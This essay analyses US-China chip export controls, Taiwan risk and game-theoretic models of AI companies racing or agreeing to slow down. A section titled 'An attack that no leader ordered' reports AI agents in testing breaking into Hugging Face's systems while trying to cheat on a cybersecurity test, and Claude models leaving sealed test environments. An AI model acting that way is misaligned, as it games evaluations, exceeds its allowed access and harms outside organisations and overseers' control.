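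Suppose China and the United States dispute something worth 1 a year, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. China's chance of winning is 0.5 now, but chip export controls will reduce it to 0.3. Attacking now gives China an expected 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 a year. Once China is weaker, the most the United States would concede to avoid war is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37 a year. If the decline is permanent and China is patient, it will attack now.

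But if Chinese factories restore the old balance after five years, the best peace the United States would then accept gives China 0.55 a year. China does better to wait, because it loses 0.08 a year for five years but can then gain up to 0.10 a year for as long as peace lasts. The argument for attacking is strongest if China's leaders think an American lead in AI will become decisive before their own chip industry catches up.

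Beijing has not acted as though it had only a few years left. A government in that position would probably have taken every H200 it could get. Engadget's "US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI" (2026) reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, so distrust may explain part of the refusal. But Beijing also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, which makes sense only if it expects to have time to improve them. Rhodium Group also finds that China has focused on spreading cheap AI through its economy. Falling behind at the frontier matters less to a government that expects most of the benefits to come from using AI.

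A chip embargo also differs from the oil embargo on Japan in 1941, because using a chip does not consume it. An embargo on new chips slows the growth of China's computing power but leaves its existing data centres running. Two of the newer measures are more like the oil embargo. The remote-access rule could take away computing power that Chinese companies already use, and the MATCH Act would let their lithography machines wear out.

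This argument is strongest on relief. The 2022 rules were a response to China's military modernisation, which no Chinese government is likely to give up, and Washington has not named a smaller concession that would end them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On those terms, relief depends on the age of the chips rather than on anything China does.

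Washington has traded away newer restrictions. After trade talks in 2025, it suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). But it then announced the remote-access rule days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry said this broke the two leaders' understandings. Trump's promises may also be less reliable since his party lost both chambers of Congress that month. In terms of the compliance condition, Beijing has good reason to expect more punishment even if it cooperates.

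### Whether the controls make Taiwan a more attractive target

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips gives it less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop working. The November rule probably strengthened his point. It led Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to suspend some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

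Controls also increase how much China could gain relative to the United States if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. Suppose the United States adds 100 units of AI computing power a year, 90 of them from Taiwanese chips. Without controls, China adds 50, of which 40 come from Taiwan. If the factories stopped, each country would add 10, and an American advantage of two to one would disappear. With strict controls, China already adds only its own 10, so stopping the factories would erase an advantage of ten to one, entirely by reducing what the United States adds. The effect would take time, since chips already in data centres would keep working, and it will shrink as Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, builds more factories in Arizona.

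Capturing the factories is a much weaker motive. In 2022 a prominent Chinese economist, Chen Wenling, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said nobody could run its factories after taking them by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Those suppliers include ASML.

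A war over Taiwan would also cost China far more than losing access to the chips. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, a Bloomberg Economics study of January 2024, estimated that a war would reduce China's output by 16.7% in the first year and a blockade by 8.9%. For an economy of about $19 trillion, those losses are roughly $3.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion. Huang has put China's whole AI market at $50 billion. Even if every chip were worth ten times its price to the Chinese economy, losing all of them would cost $500 billion, or about a sixth of the cost of a war. On that assumption, the actual loss would be smaller, because the controls don't stop all of these sales.

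An invasion might also fail. In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of a war game it had run 24 times. China failed to take Taiwan in most of the runs, and all sides suffered heavy losses. China's leaders would also have to consider the risks of nuclear war and of losing power, and access to chips would hardly matter by comparison.

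The argument is stronger for a limited attack. If China thought it could damage the factories' power supply by hacking without starting a war, its expected losses might be small enough for access to the chips to affect its decision. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy the factories itself. That threat is also weaker if China can no longer buy the factories' chips.

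None of these works shows that China's leaders weigh Taiwan in this way. Beijing claimed the island long before it had a chip industry. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Xi pressed Trump over Taiwan at the Shenzhen summit, while the official Chinese account of the summit did not mention chip controls. The controls probably make an attack slightly more attractive, but by much less than a change in Taiwan's politics or the military balance would.

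### China's counter-pressure

China can restrict supplies too. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to official American estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it answered a new round of chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. That October it added five more and announced rules for foreign producers that use Chinese materials, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026).

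This pressure helped win concessions. Later that month Trump cut one of his tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%, and China paused its newest rare-earth controls. In Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, called China's approach "never striking first but always striking back". That may describe its policy towards Washington, but not towards Japan. In January 2026 China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in a dispute that began with the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan.

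China has kept the threat available by suspending its minerals ban only until 27 January 2027 and its newest rare-earth controls only until 10 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and are still barred from supplying the American military. In October 2026 China also proposed controls on 23 of its AI technologies, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says cover large models, AI agents and chip design.

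A suspended ban deters better than one in force because, as Mayer and colleagues found with Russia, a government has less to lose by defiance when it is already under the penalty. Such bans also give little advantage to whichever side strikes first. If China stopped gallium exports tomorrow, the United States could still cut off chipmaking tools the day after, so neither country has to act first for fear of being disarmed.

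But both countries' leverage will shrink. Suppose a Chinese minerals ban would do 10 units of damage to the United States today but only 2 in five years, once the country has new mines and refineries. If China expects a serious dispute within that time, it has a reason to start it sooner. The United States faces the same problem because China is learning to make its own chipmaking tools.

Mutual vulnerability seems so far to have limited the severity of economic measures, but it did not stop Washington from issuing the November rule. China's foreign ministry called the rule a "typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But a week later Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, had argued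 in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that new rare-earth controls would wreck the truce and that China's best option was to keep Trump on its side. Beijing's restraint may last only as long as it thinks Trump can hold back the rest of his government.

### What would tell the two readings apart

If China's leaders think their chance to act is running out, they will probably start buying every foreign chip they can, while stockpiling fuel and food and moving financial reserves out of Western reach. Stockpiling chips alone would be weaker evidence, since a government that expected only tighter controls would do the same. China has more reason to wait if the share of working chips from its factories rises from 40% towards 80%. The situation would be dangerous if Chinese factories stopped improving while American models pulled further ahead.

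If chip export controls work as containment, American officials should lose interest in sabotage and intervention while the US keeps its lead. If they keep preparing for both despite a large lead, the controls are doing little to reassure them.

The timing of Chinese military pressure on Taiwan would also help show whether the controls provoke China. China held very large exercises around the island in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taipei, and in May 2024, days after a new Taiwanese president took office. Neither followed a major new chip rule. If exercises, or intrusions into Taiwanese factories' networks, began to follow such rules, the case that the controls provoke China would become much stronger.

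## Competing AI companies: deploying first and agreeing to slow down

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and each worries about what its rivals will do first. For a company, going first usually means deploying a powerful new system before anyone else has one, rather than attacking, as it would for a state with missiles. Deploying first takes customers, investors and perhaps a lasting technical lead from a rival, but unlike an attack, it leaves the rival's computers and staff untouched.

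Companies have much less reason than states to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hacking a competitor is a crime, and the competitor could sue. But good security cannot stop a rival from deploying first, so a company that feels safe from attack may still feel it has to hurry.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even a very large danger may not make everyone cautious. He first circulated his model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In it, two players, which can be countries or large companies, race to deploy AGI.

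Suppose the system is worth *V* if it works safely, which has probability π. If it doesn't, it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, including the one that held back. Deploying costs *I*, and the player that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. The two players can then expect:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once

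*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π].

Suppose *I* is 1, the follower gets nothing and the chance of safe deployment is 0.5. Each player then deploys if the prize exceeds 2, whether it would lose 10 or a million in a catastrophe.

Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π].

In the example, this threshold is 2 + *D*. Suppose *D* is 10 and the prize is 6. The leader's expected payoff is then 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the follower's is −5. Both players would do better if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow.

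| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Players deploy when the prize exceeds | Worthwhile for the leader above | Worthwhile for both players together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Its width, the second threshold minus the first, grows from 10 to 100 as the catastrophe gets worse. The subtraction in the paper's Proposition 3 is in the wrong order, which would make the width negative, but the conclusion that the region widens is correct.

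Time spent on safety research narrows the region. Tan assumes the chance of safe deployment rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Under his formula, if a certain amount of research gives a 50% chance, twice as much gives 75%. With *D* at 10, the extra research lowers the prize above which deployment is worthwhile from 12 to about 4.7. But players who deploy as soon as the prize exceeds 2 won't take the extra time.

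A company that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%. If the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, is 10, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 1. That equals the cost of deploying, so it deploys however small the prize is. Both companies can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. The loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger *D* makes each company hurry more. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, since it would raise everyone's estimate of *D* without changing who wins the prize.

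### Whether a rival would deploy anyway

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence, where a worse catastrophe does deter a first strike. Here π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and a player that waits gets 0 because neither side attacks. With the same numbers, striking is better than waiting only if the prize exceeds 12 when *D* is 10, or 102 when *D* is 100.

Acting first has the same payoff in the nuclear and AI cases. The results differ only because Tan assumes that when a player waits, a nuclear rival holds back while an AI rival deploys. He explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that is already under way.

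A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if a player waits, and suppose that otherwise neither deploys and both get 0. If the follower gets no prize, deploying is better when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*] / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Deploy above, if *D* is 10 | Deploy above, if *D* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
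| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold unless the rival is certain to deploy. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, a catastrophic loss of 100 raises the threshold from 2 to 12. Tan's result therefore describes companies well when each is certain the other will deploy, but it doesn't show that they have to be certain of this.

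Three RAND researchers reached a more hopeful result with a simpler game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance *x* of winning, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. Mutual restraint is stable when

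(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.2. A country then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24 by accelerating. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does. If the shared cost is 30, neither gains by abandoning a slowdown while the other keeps to it.

A mutual race is also stable, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries will bear the shared cost whatever the other does. Tan's cancellation therefore applies here, but only to a country that expects its rival to accelerate. In the RAND game, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 24/*c*, where *c* is the shared cost. That threshold is 80% when the shared cost is 30 and 24% when it is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, provided the countries already have some trust in each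 other.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that even less trust is required. In their view, anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous. Rivals might go to war to stop its development, the winner might lose control of the system, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

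In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. The printed table lists the payoffs in a different order, which contradicts the text because it would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

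That low figure comes from the large gap they chose between 10 and 1. Another of their examples requires far more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

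These examples all describe a single decision, but AI companies revise their plans every few months and can respond to what a rival has just done. Abraham and colleagues also study this repeated case. In each period AGI may arrive, and if it doesn't, both sides earn something from their ordinary work. Suppose each earns 5 a period under mutual restraint, 3 in a mutual race and 7 if it accelerates alone. Suppose also that the shared cost is 10, which is too low to support restraint when the game is played only once.

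If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, a company that breaks a slowdown agreement gains about 6, partly from higher sales and partly from a better chance of winning. But it loses about 28, because the other side will race from then on and both will face the shared danger, so the company keeps the agreement. If the chance is 50%, the gain rises to 14 and the loss falls to 12, so the company breaks it. A slowdown is therefore harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is also when it would be most useful.

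### How companies differ from states

Second place is usually worth more to a company than to a state that fears conquest. If the follower would get 30% of the prize, the threshold for deploying in Tan's first example rises from 2 to 5. The present market looks more like this than like a winner-take-all race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning a contest that OpenAI used to lead, so being behind for a time did not ruin Anthropic. This could change if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than anyone else's.

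Unlike states, companies can make binding promises to each other, because courts enforce their contracts. Tan proposes that a company post a large sum before it deploys, and forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To make the deployment threshold match what is best for both companies, the sum has to be twice *D*, the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe, so it is 20 when *D* is 10. But in his formula, the company loses the money only if the system proves unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing the money, as he describes, 10 would be enough. He admits that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but the method might work for smaller disasters.

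He also proposes that the winner share the prize. In the example, the second company would have to receive about 45% of it when *D* is 10, and over 49% when *D* is 100. Investors who paid for the race would resist giving away that much.

Staff can also make secrecy harder. Researchers move between the leading companies, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic. A company that secretly broke a slowdown agreement would need many employees to keep quiet, including some who might soon work for a competitor.

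Competition law is an obstacle to agreements to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that American courts ordinarily condemn any agreement between competitors to limit output, without asking whether it had a good purpose. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI models could count as such an agreement. In an earlier case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

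Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and the others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but the others may not follow. If the companies sign an agreement, the notices, checks and penalties that make it work also help prove that they agreed. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend in court, but one company's test result can still hold back another's products. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require the pause, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

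An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If China is six months behind and American companies halve their pace, China will catch up in a year, provided it keeps its current pace. But China might slow down too, because its developers rely partly on distilling American models. American companies can therefore slow down for a while without losing their lead, but nobody knows for how long.

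### An attack that no leader ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also left test environments that should have been sealed and entered the real systems of outside organisations.

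Threats and assurances influence what leaders decide, but no leader decided on these attacks. Even a sincere promise from OpenAI's executives never to hack Hugging Face would not have protected it. Fear of lawsuits may make companies contain their agents better, much as it makes factories safer. That would reduce the chance of an accidental attack but not eliminate it, and in Schelling's model, two nervous rivals may attack deliberately once the chance of an accident is high enough.

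Hugging Face did not have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had time to investigate and publish their findings. A government that discovered a rival's agents in its military networks during a crisis might not wait for an investigation. It would also have little reason to believe the rival's claim that the agents had acted without orders.

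### What the companies have promised

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

In 2026, Anthropic tried to address this by saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer gives a rival reason to think it can hold back without giving Anthropic the lead. But the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until the others act, and if every company makes the same offer, one company's refusal to slow down is enough to keep them all racing. The companies would also have to agree on who counts as near the frontier, what starts a pause and what ends it.

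In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the three steps. Anthropic would first give independent evaluators the same access as its own employees, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. The last and hardest step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators access too. Elon Musk backed the proposal but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

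Musk's version would let much of the race continue, because a company can use an unreleased system for its own research and extend its lead. It also would not prevent accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had not released, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

Critics have asked who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new ones that can't afford to comply.

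The RAND payoffs show why a company that is behind might refuse to slow down. Suppose a slowdown would preserve the leader's 70% chance of reaching AGI first, while an open race would give both companies an even chance. If the prizes are 100 for first place and 20 for second, and the shared danger from racing lowers each company's payoff by 10, the trailing company expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 from the slowdown and 60 − 10 = 50 from the race. It will agree to slow down only if it thinks the danger would reduce its payoff by more than 16, or if the leader offers it something in return.

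Amodei's motives matter less if a law requires companies to slow down. The American Conservative quotes him as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it covers companies that won't cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November, proposing principles for legislation and listing steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the technology commentator Alberto (2026) in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That reaction fits the example of the trailing company, since a freeze would keep China behind.

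On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted it to mean that companies should press ahead and police themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

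CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the companies and the administration set on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. These measures might catch the next group of agents that leaves its test environment, but a company could meet every deadline while training new models as fast as before.

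### How anyone could check a slowdown

A slowdown in AI research is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. They would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They admit that general limits on AI would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would learn too many secrets. They hope a superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI work. This seems doubtful for companies whose most advanced models are also their main products, because a data centre used to train a dangerous model may look from outside like one used to answer customers' questions.

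Someone therefore has to check from inside the company. In October, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees desks, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

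Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, needs approval to publish. Before the METR arrangement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared losing trade secrets.

The companies also choose who evaluates them. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, although the two already run a business group together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Tom's Guide says each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety.

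Testing for dangerous behaviour at one company is not enough to sustain a slowdown, because its rivals also need to know that it has kept its promise to slow down. A single auditor could work inside all the companies and tell each one only whether the others had stayed within an agreed limit, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. This would reveal few trade secrets, but the companies might still need a change in the law to protect them from lawsuits over the arrangement.

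The auditor could deter cheating without catching every violation. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a company expects 60 if both keep to the slowdown and 74 if it cheats unnoticed. If the auditor catches it early enough for the other company to respond, both race and it expects 50. A company therefore does better by keeping to the slowdown if the chance of being caught in time is above 58%.

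Tan expects perfect monitoring to calm companies while AGI is still far off, since each can see that it has time for safety work. But near the end of the race, a company that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own untested system. Tan therefore wants companies to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, so that the company in second place has less to lose by waiting.
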